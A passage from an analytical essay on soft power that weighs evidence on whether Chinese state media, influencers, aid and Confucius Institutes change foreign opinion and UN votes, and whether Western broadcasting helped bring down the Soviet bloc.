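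Incerti and colleagues had expected state media to improve opinion, as it had in the 19-country study. But that study did not include Americans, and its Chinese videos promoted China's own political and economic record. The state clips on the copied TikTok included the foreign ministry attacking Donald Trump's tariffs and Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow, while the influencers showed electric cars, fast trains and skylines. Americans may dislike hearing a foreign government criticise their country. They may also trust an influencer more than a broadcaster whose label names its owner. The experiment used real videos, so it cannot separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message.

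Estimates for individual clips are less informative because each participant saw several, and the effect of one clip can be mixed with the effects of the others. The state clip with the most negative estimate showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road.

People who could skip videos watched an average of 28 percent of each influencer video and 27 percent of each state media video, compared with 20 percent of clips from TikTok's most popular entertainment accounts. This may explain why influencers raised favourability about as much whether or not people could skip. It also suggests that the difficulty with CGTN is getting people to turn it on, which they don't have to do when videos appear in a feed.

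The policy questions measure something closer to what a government wants. Participants who had to watch influencers became more supportive of cooperating with China on trade and security, and less inclined to call it an enemy. Among those free to skip, these effects were less than half as large, and only the effect on trade was statistically significant. Those who had to watch state media also became more supportive of cooperation, even though they liked China no better. That result is not statistically significant under every correction for testing many outcomes, but it fits Goldsmith and Horiuchi's argument that opinions of a country and of a policy can change independently.

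The survey also offered participants an Amnesty International petition that commemorated the 1989 Tiananmen killings and condemned the Chinese government. Neither kind of video changed how many people clicked through to sign it, as Incerti and colleagues had predicted. The petition is a slightly odd test of persuasion, because someone can admire Chinese trains and still condemn the killings. But the result does show that warmer feelings towards China did not make people less willing to criticise its government on a subject where their views were probably settled.

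### Time, rival messages and governments

The 19-country study and the TikTok study did not follow people after the survey ended, but a few experiments inside China did look for lasting effects. *The Effects of Television News Propaganda* (Pan, Shao and Xu, 2020) found that imitation state news still influenced viewers' policy preferences up to 48 hours later. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022) found that hostility to foreigners lasted up to a week after people watched nationalist videos. Both studies concern a government addressing its own citizens, who may be easier to persuade than foreigners. Leaders' visits have the longest measured effect, but it would fade before most parliaments could debate a treaty.

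Real audiences can see such videos every day, and repetition might make the effects last. It could also weaken them or provoke competing messages. In the 19-country experiment, China's gain on the political question fell from 38 points when people watched two Chinese videos to 16 when they watched one Chinese and one American video. Some of that drop may have come from seeing one fewer Chinese video.

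In *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, Kao (2026) tested a longer campaign amid real competition. Before Taiwan's January 2020 election, Kao gave participants incentives to read political news from the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has large business interests in China and openly promotes pro-Beijing views. After two weeks, 15.9 percent of those who had not intended to vote for Han Kuo-yu, Beijing's preferred candidate, had shifted towards him. The effect came mainly from voters without a party and those already friendly to China, and there were signs that sceptics moved the other way.

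This is the strongest evidence that a pro-Beijing message can persuade people even when they hear opposing arguments every day. But the participants had an incentive to read the newspaper, and it is a local outlet whose owners are friendly to Beijing, so its influence does not quite fit Nye's idea of open attraction. Han lost the election by 57 percent to 39.

None of these studies measured whether a government changed a policy. Leaders' visits have exact dates, so researchers could check what the host government agreed to in the following weeks, but an agreement could come either from the public warming to the visitor or from a bargain the leaders struck in private. A better test would compare visits that involved similar private talks but received different amounts of news coverage, to see whether host governments conceded more when their publics saw more of the visitor.

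## What China's spending on its image has bought

China has been trying to improve its image abroad on a large scale since about 2007. It has paid for television channels, news bureaus, language institutes, scholarships, official visits, roads and ports. Experiments show that Chinese videos can change viewers' minds, but it is harder to tell what the whole effort has achieved, partly because nobody outside the Chinese government knows what it costs.

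### Where the spending figures come from

The most commonly repeated figure for China's spending on its image is $10 billion a year. In *China's Soft-Power Push*, Shambaugh (2015) wrote that nobody knows for sure how much China spends, but that analysts put its annual budget for "external propaganda" at around $10 billion. He did not name the analysts or explain what they had counted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Soft Power Offensive*, citing The Economist, presents the number as Shambaugh's own estimate. *ECP Monitor Fact Sheet China*, from the German cultural relations institute ifa, puts the Chinese government's support at about €9 billion, and its only source is an Economist article with $10 billion in the headline. All of these sources seem to repeat one number of unknown origin.

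An older figure is easier to trace. In January 2009 the South China Morning Post's *Beijing in 45b yuan global media drive* reported, citing one unnamed source, that the Ministry of Finance had set aside 45 billion yuan (about $6.6 billion) for the main state media to expand overseas. The three largest organisations, China Central Television (CCTV), Xinhua and the People's Daily, could each receive up to 15 billion yuan if they proposed worthwhile projects. The total was therefore the most they could receive, over an unspecified number of years, and none of it had yet been spent. Bandurski (2009), in *Li Changchun on the media and China's global influence*, recalled one foreign journalist after another asking for comment on the figure. The German fact sheet also reports a pledge of nearly €6 billion a year for foreign media from 2019 onward. That is almost exactly $6.6 billion at the 2019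 exchange rate, so somebody may have mistaken the single sum from 2009 for an annual one.

The Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2023) gives a much lower figure for propaganda spending, over $1.5 billion a year since 2008. But ifa lists a budget of about €2 billion for the international broadcaster CGTN alone. It is also unclear how much of this money is a subsidy, since state media earn some revenue from sales. Xinhua had 80,000 paying subscribers in 2010, according to Shambaugh, and offers its reports more cheaply than Western news agencies do.

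Shambaugh contrasted the $10 billion with the $666 million that the State Department spent on public diplomacy in 2014. The State Department figure excludes America's international broadcasters, which had their own budget. China probably spends more than the United States, but the fifteen-to-one ratio is not a reliable measure of how much more.

Development projects are easier to count because other governments take part in them. In *Ties That Bind*, Custer, Russell and colleagues (2018) at AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, compiled what China had committed to 25 countries in East Asia and the Pacific between 2000 and 2016. The U.S. State Department funded the work. Infrastructure, humanitarian aid, budget support and debt relief totaled about $48 billion, an average of $2.8 billion a year, and infrastructure made up 95 percent of it. Much of the money was loans, some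 of which China would have made for commercial reasons anyway. The total therefore reflects how much Chinese finance people could see around them, but it is a poor measure of what China gave up to be liked.

### Confucius Institutes and scholarships

Confucius Institutes are centres that teach Chinese language and culture, usually inside a foreign university. The Chinese agency that ran them said it had spent more than $2 billion on them from 2008 to 2016, according to ifa, and stopped publishing the figure after that. That is a little over $220 million a year, or about 2 percent of the supposed $10 billion. The money bought a network that by 2019 had 548 institutes and 1,193 smaller classrooms in schools.

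Critics also accused the institutes of restricting academic freedom. At a Chinese studies conference in Portugal in 2014, the head of the agency ordered staff to tear out the pages of the programme that mentioned Taiwan. Nearly all of the 118 institutes in the United States closed between 2010 and 2022, according to *The Global Reassessment of Confucius Institutes* in Diálogo Américas, a magazine published by the American military. Most of the affected universities kept teaching Chinese under other arrangements. The British Council's *Trends in soft power 2020-25* reports that the worldwide network shrank from 990 locations to 459 between 2024 and 2025. According to China Observers, Beijing is turning to more receptive regions.

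Custer and colleagues found that people in Asian and Pacific countries with more Confucius Institutes tended to see China as more influential and its influence as more positive. They were not clearly more inclined to see China's path to development as the one to follow. But a university has to agree to host an institute, and countries that had more military disputes with China were less likely to have one. The institutes may therefore be a result of goodwill towards China rather than its cause.

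Shambaugh counted about 20,000 Chinese scholarships a year for foreign students in 2015. The ifa fact sheet lists 63,000 for 2019, 30,000 of them reserved for Africa. Filipinos whom AidData interviewed called exchanges with China highly effective, but some admitted that China offered more study places than Filipinos wanted.

### How roads and railways affect opinion

Shambaugh thought China was getting very little for its money. He cited a 2014 BBC poll in which positive views of China's influence had fallen by 14 percentage points since 2005, and concluded that soft power "cannot be bought." But opinion might have fallen further without the spending.

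*Measuring the Influence of China's Belt and Road Initiative* (Oliver and Jungdahl, 2021) makes a more useful comparison, between countries that received a lot of Chinese investment relative to the size of their economies and countries that received little or none. Oliver and Jungdahl worked at the university of the American intelligence agencies. The initiative is an infrastructure programme that China launched in 2013. Between 2005 and 2018, China's annual investment abroad rose from $19 billion to $198 billion.

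| Measure | Chinese investment | 2005 | 2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of China | High | 61.5% | 52.4% | −9.1 |
| Favourable view of China | Low or none | 55.1% | 44.1% | −11.0 |
| UN votes matching China's | High | 80.9% | 72.9% | −8.0 |
| UN votes matching China's | Low or none | 70.6% | 64.9% | −5.7 |

Opinion of China fell about two points less in countries where it invested heavily, while their agreement with China at the United Nations fell about two points more. Both differences are too small to mean much. The polls covered only 34 countries, which were richer and freer on average than the countries the programme was meant for. Investment also includes Chinese companies' purchases of foreign firms, which few people may notice or feel grateful for.

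Studies of individual projects come closer to showing cause and effect. *Can Aid Buy Foreign Public Support?* (Wellner, Dreher and colleagues, 2025) matches the dates of Chinese development projects to Gallup polls in 126 countries from 2006 to 2017. One method tests whether opinion changes when a project is completed, allowing for lasting differences between places and for events that affect many places at once. The other uses the fact that China has more money to lend in some years than in others, for reasons unrelated to any one recipient's opinion of it. If opinion improves after the extra projects in those years, the improvement cannot be why the country got them.

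Completed projects raised support for the Chinese government. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Aid Buy Foreign Public Support?* (2022), estimated that one additional project raised support by more than 3 percentage points in the short run and by 0.2 points in the longer run. The short-run gain is slightly larger than the 2.3 points that leaders gain from visiting a country, and most of it fades too. If the lasting effects added up, support in a country with twenty projects would end up 4 points higher.

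Blair, Marty and Roessler (2021), in *Foreign Aid and Soft Power*, came to a different conclusion about Africa. They used surveys from 38 countries to compare people near completed projects with people near sites where a donor had only planned one. Chinese aid did not increase support for China among the people it was supposed to benefit, and may have reduced it. American aid appeared to increase support for the United States. Chinese aid also increased support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers, perhaps because living with a Chinese project made people think better of the alternatives.

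The two studies probably disagree because they measured effects at different distances from the projects. Africa being different cannot explain the disagreement, because Wellner and colleagues found that projects improved opinion of China in African countries too. Suppose China builds a railway that is on the news for weeks. Support for China rises by 3 points across the country, but by only 1 point in the towns along the line, where people have lost land or failed to get jobs on the site. A study of national opinion would find a gain of about 3 points, while a study comparing those towns with towns where China has only planned a railway would find a loss of 2, and both would be right. Wellner and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the longer-run gain was smaller among people who lived close to a completed project.

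Another possible reason is that people near a planned project are already pleased about it, which would make the completed ones look worse by comparison. Some people may also not know that China paid, a possibility Blair and colleagues discuss in their supplementary materials.

The national effect matters more for foreign policy, because a president deciding how to vote at the United Nations has little reason to care about opinion in a few towns beside a railway. But Wellner and colleagues estimated the lasting national effect at only 0.2 points a project.

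Private investment may do even less to make people like a country. Brookings' *Foreign investment is not making friends for China or the US* reports that Africans living near American companies' projects see the United States as more influential and China as less so, while Chinese companies' projects have the opposite effect. But people can think a country is influential without liking it, as the soft power rankings also showed.

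### China's ratings after America's decline

China's standing looks much better next to America's in the latest polls, partly because America's has fallen. China now outscores the United States in Gallup's survey and in most of the places the Pew Research Center polled in 2026. It could not have taken the lead in Gallup's survey without the American decline, since its approval in 2025 was three points below America's in 2024. American losses also account for almost nine-tenths of the narrowing of the gap between the two countries in Brand Finance's 2026 index.

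It is less clear why people rate China itself as they do. Part of any recent gain in its ratings is probably recovery from the pandemic. Oliver and Jungdahl note that by October 2020, after widespread criticism of Beijing's handling of the coronavirus, negative views of China had reached their highest level in more than a decade of Pew polling. A return to normal from that point would look like a success for Chinese public diplomacy even if the diplomacy had achieved nothing.

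The spending is unlikely to explain a rapid improvement in China's image. China's network of Confucius Institutes shrank by more than half between 2024 and 2025, and the lasting effect of development projects is too small to move world opinion in a year. The United States cut back its own efforts at the same time, closing its aid agency as a separate body and putting Voice of America staff on leave. These cuts may have helped China by reducing its competition.

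However, people who turn against the United States do not necessarily warm to China. In an earlier survey by Afrobarometer, a research network that polls across Africa, 63 percent of people welcomed China's engagement and 60 percent welcomed America's, and people who felt positively about one were more likely to feel positively about the other. To find out how much China has gained from Donald Trump's unpopularity, researchers could compare countries he threatened with tariffs or worse with similar countries he mostly left alone. If opinion of China improved about equally in both groups, his conduct probably had little to do with it.

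### Votes at the United Nations

Votes in the UN General Assembly are a convenient measure of policy because all governments vote on the same resolutions. Custer and colleagues found that Asian and Pacific countries voted with China more often when they received more official visits, more Confucius Institutes and more aid on generous terms. They voted with China less often when more Chinese companies had arrived in the previous year, possibly because people resented how those companies treated their workers.

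These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that China wins votes by winning over the public, because the kinds of project associated with better public opinion were not the ones associated with votes. Infrastructure that people could easily see was associated with more positive views of China's influence, while votes were associated with less visible infrastructure, which Custer and colleagues describe as the pet projects of leaders. Similarly, generous aid was associated with votes, but people thought better of China's influence where its loans were less generous.

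The statistics cannot show whether the spending or the support for China came first, though. Countries unwilling to vote with China generally received less money from it, so China may be rewarding governments that already agree with it. Samantha Custer, the study's lead author, acknowledges in *Chinese public diplomacy in East Asia and the Pacific* (Wooley 2018) that the data could identify only associations.

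Oliver and Jungdahl found that countries where people like China more also tend to vote with it more, though with large exceptions. Only about 20 percent of Japanese viewed China favourably, yet Japan voted with it about 60 percent of the time. About 40 percent of Americans and 50 percent of Israelis viewed China favourably, but their governments voted with it only about 20 percent of the time. Many resolutions have nothing to do with China, and governments side with China on them for their own reasons. The agenda also changes from year to year, so the decline in agreement with China between 2005 and 2018 may partly reflect which resolutions came up.

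Oliver and Jungdahl also checked whether Chinese investment affected votes or opinion one to six years later, and found no consistent relationship. Earlier research on China's trade with Africa and Latin America from 1992 to 2006 had found that economic ties brought countries closer to China's positions. Oliver and Jungdahl suspect that fear of China as a military threat has since weakened this effect, particularly in Asia.

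### Winning over leaders

The interviews in *Ties That Bind* show how China can get what it wants from a government without winning over the public. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines visited China three times in less than two years. At a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in 2017, he declined to discuss an international ruling in favour of Philippine claims in the South China Sea, and the same year he invited China to set up the Philippines' third telecommunications company. Ordinary Filipinos remained suspicious of Chinese money. Duterte was close to being a pivotal decision-maker, but what China gained from him depended on his staying in office. In 2023 his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., gave American forces access to four more bases.

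Policies friendly to China may not be the result of its diplomacy. Malaysia avoided criticising Beijing over Tibet and Xinjiang and limited its dealings with Taiwan, but it had long done so. It also said little about Chinese incursions into waters Malaysia claims. Some of AidData's interviewees attributed this to China's diplomacy, though Malaysia may simply have wanted to avoid a fight it could not win.

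Fiji's government moved further toward China. China had committed about $360 million to bridges, roads and ports there since 2009 and had formed a ten-year partnership with a newspaper that Fiji's government backed. Fiji endorsed Beijing's position on Taiwan in 2014 and later closed its trade office in Taipei. In July 2017 Fijian police helped Chinese officers arrest 77 Chinese nationals and send them to China without formal charges.

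Some people who worked with Chinese institutions thought those institutions had little influence on policy. The National Interest's *10 Essential Facts About Chinese Aid in Africa* describes an older ranking of 86 development institutions that placed the Export-Import Bank of China 59th, Chinese embassies 70th and the China Development Bank 75th. But that ranking is about advice on domestic policy, and China may care much more about a government's votes at the United Nations than about domestic matters such as schools.

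Recognition of Taiwan should be one of the best tests of China's influence. Beijing asks governments to break relations with Taipei, they either do or don't, and the date is public. Solomon Islands and Kiribati switched to Beijing in September 2019, Honduras in March 2023 and Nauru in January 2024. In the smaller Pacific countries, about 90 percent of the Chinese activity that AidData counted consisted of official visits, and winning recognition was one of its main aims.

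Money is usually a factor when governments switch diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China. Honduras's foreign minister, Eduardo Enrique Reina, said his country switched because it was heavily in debt and Taiwan had refused to provide more aid. That is a bargain, and Nye defines payment as hard power. A government might also find China attractive as a model, but the switch alone doesn't show that it does.

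### Telling attraction from payment

Almost all the evidence on China and policy has the same problem. A country that China courts tends to get loans, trade, visits, a Confucius Institute and favourable news coverage, all within a few years. If it then votes with China, its people may have come to like China, its leaders may want another loan, or its exporters may fear losing their biggest customer. China may also have given the country money because its government already agreed with China.

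The method Wellner and colleagues used for opinion would not solve this problem for votes. In years when China has more to lend, recipient countries get more money and their people also become friendlier to China. If their governments then voted with China more often, researchers could not tell whether the money or the change in public opinion was responsible.

Researchers can at least estimate how much a project is likely to change UN votes through public opinion. In Goldsmith and Horiuchi's model, a rise of 53 points in net opinion of American foreign policy increased agreement with the United States at the General Assembly by about 8 points. A new Chinese project raises approval by about 3 points in the short run, which would improve net opinion by 3 to 6 points, depending on whether the new supporters were previously undecided or opposed. If opinion of China works in the same way, that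 would change between one vote in 200 and one in 100. The estimate is rough because it applies a result about the United States to China, and Goldsmith and Horiuchi may have overstated the effect. But if a project changed many more votes than this, most of them would have to come from something other than its popularity with the public.

A better test would use the timing of projects. Leaders get much of what they want when China commits the money, because they can announce the project and start awarding contracts. The public mostly benefits after the project is finished, which is also when Wellner and colleagues found that opinion of China improves. If governments start voting with China soon after the commitment, before opinion has changed, China has probably bought the votes. If they start only after completion, and mainly in countries where opinion improved, attraction becomes a more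 plausible cause. Leaders could also vote with China after completion because they hope for a second project, so it would help to look separately at governments that have no further loans under discussion.

Wellner and colleagues already have precise dates for when China committed to each project and when work began and ended, and the voting records are public. Nobody appears to have combined the two in this way.

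## Western broadcasting and the collapse of the Soviet bloc

People who argue that soft power can change history most often cite the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Western stations broadcast to the region for four decades, tens of millions of people listened, and between 1989 and 1991 the regimes fell. There is less risk of confusing attraction with payment here than with China's loans and railways, because a radio programme puts no money in the target government's budget. But the Soviet Union had many other problems at the same time.

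### What the stations broadcast

Voice of America, which began in 1942, carried news and explained the United States to foreigners. Its presenter Willis Conover introduced a generation of Russians and Poles to jazz. Radio Free Europe began broadcasting to Eastern Europe in 1950, and Radio Liberty to the Soviet Union in 1953. Both imitated the national stations these countries might have had without censorship. Their émigré staff covered local politics, farming, religion and sport, and read from banned books such as *Doctor Zhivago*. When Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a closed session in 1956, the Soviet media did not report the speech, and Radio Liberty broadcast a smuggled copy back into the country.

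The CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty until 1971. A KGB official later conceded that 99 percent of what they broadcast was true, according to *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, the Hoover Institution's report on a 2004 conference of historians, former broadcasters and former communist officials. But the secret funding was deceptive, so the stations only partly fit Nye's idea of open attraction.

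The BBC stayed detached from its listeners' politics. Eugeniusz Smolar, a former head of its Polish service, told the conference that people in the Soviet bloc trusted it more than other Western stations and often used it to check Radio Free Europe's reports. He also thought its detachment made it ineffective at bringing about change.

The American stations outlived the Soviet Union, but in March 2025 Donald Trump ordered the agency that oversees them to shrink to the minimum the law required. The agency put Voice of America's staff on leave and tried to end the grant to the now-merged Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Both decisions led to long court battles. The European Union gave Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty emergency funding that spring. Radio Free Asia, a newer sister station, suspended its news production in October 2025.

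### Estimating an audience from outside

Soviet officials would have regarded Western audience research as close to espionage, so Radio Liberty questioned Soviet citizens who were travelling abroad. Eugene Parta, who ran this research for many years, describes the method in the Hoover Institution's *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*. Independent institutes carried out more than 50,000 interviews between 1972 and 1990. Travellers were more likely than other Soviet citizens to be male, urban, educated, middle-aged and members of the Communist Party, and Parta's team used an MIT computer simulation to correct for these differences. The Soviet state had vetted every traveller, however, and the team could not correct for any resulting bias towards loyal citizens. Some travellers may also have been unwilling to admit that they listened to Radio Liberty.

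According to the Hoover Institution's *Executive Summary* of Parta's findings, about a quarter of Soviet adults heard a Western station in an average week between 1978 and 1990. Voice of America reached around 15 percent until 1988, while the BBC and Radio Liberty each reached between 5 and 10 percent. Audiences in Eastern Europe were larger. Similar surveys of travellers found that 40 to 50 percent of Polish adults regularly listened to Radio Free Europe for most of the time between the early 1960s and 1989.

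In a secret study around 1980, sociologists at the Soviet Academy of Sciences surveyed 6,365 people in six cities and found that 27 percent listened to Western radio every week. In the Hoover Institution's *Epilogue. Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives*, Parta calls this very close to his own estimates of 20 to 26 percent for 1979 to 1981.

Parta's figures match the Soviet ones less closely than they appear to, because his cover the whole country and the Soviet ones cover only cities, where listening was more common. About 62 percent of the Soviet population was urban. If people in the countryside were half as likely to listen, the Soviet survey implies a national rate of 22 percent. If hardly any of them listened, as the Soviet sociologists assumed, it implies about 17 percent, which would still be a remarkable audience for foreign radio. Parta may therefore have overestimated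 the audience somewhat, although people questioned inside the Soviet Union had more reason to hide their listening.

Parta's department had a stake in finding large audiences. In *Under the Radar*, Parta recalls that its figures helped Radio Liberty survive several attacks from American officials and members of Congress. The Soviet survey shows that the audience was real, but it differs from the traveller surveys on why people listened. About 69 percent of listeners in the Soviet survey mentioned music and entertainment, compared with about 20 percent in the traveller surveys. Parta attributes the gap to young people, who seldom travelled abroad.

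### The evidence that the broadcasts mattered

Communist governments treated the broadcasts as dangerous. Soviet engineers eventually built some 3,000 transmitters to drown them out, and at the height of the Cold War jamming cost considerably more than broadcasting, according to the Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*. The Soviet Union jammed Radio Liberty from its first day on air until November 1988. Within a year after the jamming stopped, the station's weekly audience rose from 10 percent of adults to almost 17 percent, though most of the new listeners came from other Western stations.

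Archives and interviews also show that communist leaders worried about Western broadcasts. Polish leaders received daily transcripts of Radio Free Europe. In the 1980s the Polish polling centre that reported to them lowered its figure for the station's 1980 audience from 48 percent to 15, apparently to please them. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered the death of Noel Bernard, who directed the station's Romanian service, and Romanian foreign intelligence files seem to indicate that Bernard's death in the 1980s was intentional.

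None of this proves that the broadcasts changed minds, since a frightened government can overestimate a threat. Parta's surveys are better evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, 47 percent of Western radio listeners disapproved of the Soviet action, compared with 11 percent of non-listeners. More people first heard about the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident from Western radio (36 percent) than from Soviet television (28 percent).

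Leaders also testified to the broadcasts' importance. Václav Havel, the dissident who became president of Czechoslovakia, called their influence "great and profound." Markus Wolf, East Germany's spymaster, considered Radio Free Europe the West's most effective means of influence. During the attempted coup of August 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev followed Western radio while the plotters held him in Crimea, and 30 percent of Muscovites listened to Radio Liberty, according to the Hoover Institution's *August 1991*. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, thanked the station by letting it open a bureau in Moscow.

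The testimony shows that these men valued the stations, but it is weaker evidence of what the stations changed. A simpler explanation for the gap in opinion about the airliner is that critics of the Soviet system were the most likely to listen, so many listeners would have distrusted the official story anyway. Western radio also seems to have had little effect on Soviet opinion of Poland's Solidarity movement, which Soviet media presented as a threat. About half of the Soviet citizens in Parta's surveys opposed the movement and about a quarter supported it.

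Historians at the 2004 conference doubted that the broadcasts had much effect on policy. Oldřich Tůma concluded that the broadcasts never set off a crisis in Czechoslovakia or decisively influenced its government. Jane Curry, who interviewed forty senior Polish communists, found that their worries about Radio Free Europe had not affected major decisions such as the imposition of martial law in 1981. The political scientist Ken Jowitt suggested that secret listening could help a regime, because people could feel they were resisting without the risk of doing so in public.

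### Hungary in 1956

In the early 1950s the US government spoke of rolling back Soviet power but told its radio stations not to incite uprisings. An American official in Germany described the aim as "keeping the pot boiling." When East German workers rose in June 1953, an American station in Berlin spread news of the strikes without calling for revolt, and Soviet troops put the uprising down.

Hungarians rebelled on 23 October 1956. The next day the head of jamming in Budapest told his technicians across the country to shut down their equipment, and people could hear Radio Free Europe clearly. The historian István Rév argues that the end of the jamming may itself have convinced listeners that help was coming.

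In 1956, some of Radio Free Europe's broadcasts encouraged Hungarian rebels to hope for Western military help. The station's Hungarian service gave them tactical advice. On 4 November, as Soviet tanks attacked Budapest, it read out a British newspaper's prediction that pressure on the United States to send military help would become irresistible if the Hungarians could hold out for a few days. The US government did not intend to send any. A week earlier, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said publicly that the United States did not regard the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting, and some 200,000 fled abroad.

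Hungary shows that public opinion may matter little when decision-makers do not answer to the public. Most Hungarians would have opposed Soviet rule without foreign radio, but leaders in Moscow decided whether it would continue. Radio Free Europe became more careful after 1956. During the Czechoslovak crisis of 1968, its staff studied what had gone wrong in Hungary to avoid contributing to violence.

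### What television did in East Germany

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, avoided self-selection with a natural experiment. Hills and distance kept West German television out of most of the Dresden district, while nearly everyone else in East Germany could watch it. Dresden resembled other districts in housing, spending, health care and its 1946 vote. Few people could have moved for better reception, since East Germans moved to another county about once in a lifetime.

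Kern and Hainmueller used an anonymous survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, that an East German institute had carried out in the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. About a third of respondents in Dresden ever watched West German television, compared with 98 percent elsewhere. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

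The denominator is about 0.66, so if average support for the regime were 0.10 points higher outside Dresden, the estimated effect of watching would be about 0.15 points. This is the effect on people who watched only if they lived somewhere with reception.

Watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of the communist regime. After adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller found that support rose by about 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Viewers felt more attached to East Germany, were more convinced of Marxism-Leninism, and were more likely to agree with how the government used its power. A direct comparison of viewers and non-viewers showed almost no difference, probably because discontented people were keener to watch, which hid the effect of watching.

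Entertainment seems to be the main reason. West German television raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made people feel less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they saw the crime and unemployment there, but that result could be due to chance.

Records of applications to emigrate, which were risky to file, show a similar pattern. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, while the seven other districts in the study averaged about 6. Within the district, counties without reception had more than twice the rate of counties with it. East Berlin was an exception, with excellent reception and the second-highest rate. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, local officials reported that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application. However,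 the officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate.

These results may reflect resentment in Dresden at being left out. By the 1980s, 85 to 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched West German television, and people in Dresden knew what they were missing. If so, the study measures the effect of lacking something that most other East Germans had, and it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if no East German had been able to watch.

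A regime can also lose power while many people are fairly content with it, if enough others protest. Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern therefore studied 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. As they explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), counties without West German television were no more likely to have protests than counties with it, after accounting for more than 20 other differences. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes an earlier article in which Kern reached a similar conclusion.

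This does not quite rule out an effect of television on protest. News of successful demonstrations could have encouraged people to join in while years of entertainment made them less angry, so that the two effects cancelled out. A comparison of counties also cannot capture the effect of one broadcast on one city. On the night of 9 November 1989, West German television reported the Berlin Wall open before the guards had opened it to everyone, and the report helped draw the crowds that made them do so. The East German government was already planning to relax its travel rules, so television may have changed the timing and manner of the opening more than the outcome.

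### Radio Liberty and the Russian election of 1991

Foreign radio helped the opponents of communism in Russia's presidential election of June 1991, according to Garcia-Arenas's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Essays on political economy*. Shortwave signals travel long distances by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Its condition varies from place to place for reasons unrelated to politics, so some districts could hear Radio Liberty better than others. Garcia-Arenas used NASA's measurements of the ionosphere to estimate reception in each electoral district, and found that better reception significantly increased the vote for Yeltsin and reduced support for the communists. Placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none, supported the result.

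The radio probably did not decide who won. Yeltsin received about 57 percent of the vote, some 40 points more than the runner-up. If his share had been seven points lower, he would only have been forced into a second round, which he would almost certainly have won.

The German and Russian results are compatible. West German television offered an escape from politics to people who had no real vote, whereas Radio Liberty offered political news to people about to choose a president. An election also removes most of the later stages of the conversion chain, because the listeners themselves make the decision. But Russians had this choice only because the Soviet leadership had begun to allow competitive elections.

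### Why the regimes fell when they did

Western stations had large audiences long before 1989. Radio Free Europe reached about half of Polish adults in the 1960s, and most East Germans were watching West German television by then. Audiences that stayed large for twenty years cannot explain why the regimes fell when they did. In the Soviet Union, weekly listening dropped from 25.6 percent in 1985 to 18.9 percent in 1986, just as Gorbachev's reforms were beginning. Parta links this drop to livelier Soviet media, which gave people less reason to tune in to foreign stations.

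The Soviet economy had meanwhile been slowing for years, and the price of oil, its most important export, collapsed in 1986. Several East European governments were also deep in debt to Western banks. Economic failure made the old system harder to maintain but did not determine what would replace it. Cuba and North Korea went through much worse crises in the 1990s without giving up one-party rule.

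Gorbachev responded by loosening censorship and allowing contested elections, and he refused to use the army to save his allies. That refusal probably did most to determine when their governments fell. Soviet troops had crushed popular movements in East Germany, Hungary and Czechoslovakia between 1953 and 1968, but in 1989 they stayed in their barracks. Communist leaders then fell within weeks of each other in Romania, where Radio Free Europe had the highest listening rates in the region, and in Bulgaria, where its audience was much smaller. China's government survived after sending troops against demonstrators that June.

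Jowitt considered Gorbachev's reforms and corruption within the regimes decisive. In the Hoover Institution's *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR*, Parta calls Western radio indispensable but concludes that "real change came from within." Nobody can test whether it was indispensable, because no country in the bloc went without Western broadcasts. The broadcasts may well have helped people imagine an alternative and helped dissidents find an audience. This would have mattered once Moscow stopped using force, but it is a smaller role than bringing down the regimes.

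### Yakovlev and the scientists

Foreign ideas may have influenced Gorbachev's choices by Nye's direct route, through the leaders themselves. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of Soviet foreign counterintelligence, told the 2004 conference that Radio Liberty influenced the political elite most and had little effect on ordinary listeners, apart from its entertainment. Members of that elite could read the KGB's transcripts of the broadcasts every day. He believed the transcripts had persuaded many of them that the country needed fundamental change.

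Nye cites Alexander Yakovlev, who spent 1958–59 at Columbia University as one of the first Soviet exchange students. Almost thirty years later he was in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, and was one of the main people behind Gorbachev's policy of openness. If his year in New York made him a reformer, the exchange may be among the most influential in the history of public diplomacy.

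His life offers other explanations, however. Yakovlev was in the hall when Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, and the speech shook him. After returning from Columbia, he wrote books fiercely critical of the United States. He later spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, where he and Gorbachev had long, frank conversations during a visit in 1983. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's reforming foreign minister, had never studied in the West.

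Yakovlev is also famous because of what he went on to do. The American diplomat Yale Richmond estimated that some 50,000 Soviet citizens visited the United States on exchanges between 1958 and 1988. Moscow chose many of them because they were promising or trusted, so a few were likely to reach high office whatever they learned there. Kalugin, who was at Columbia in the same year as Yakovlev, was already a KGB officer and spent three decades in the service before publicly turning against it. Measuring the effect of the exchanges would require comparing the people who went with similar officials who were considered but stayed at home.

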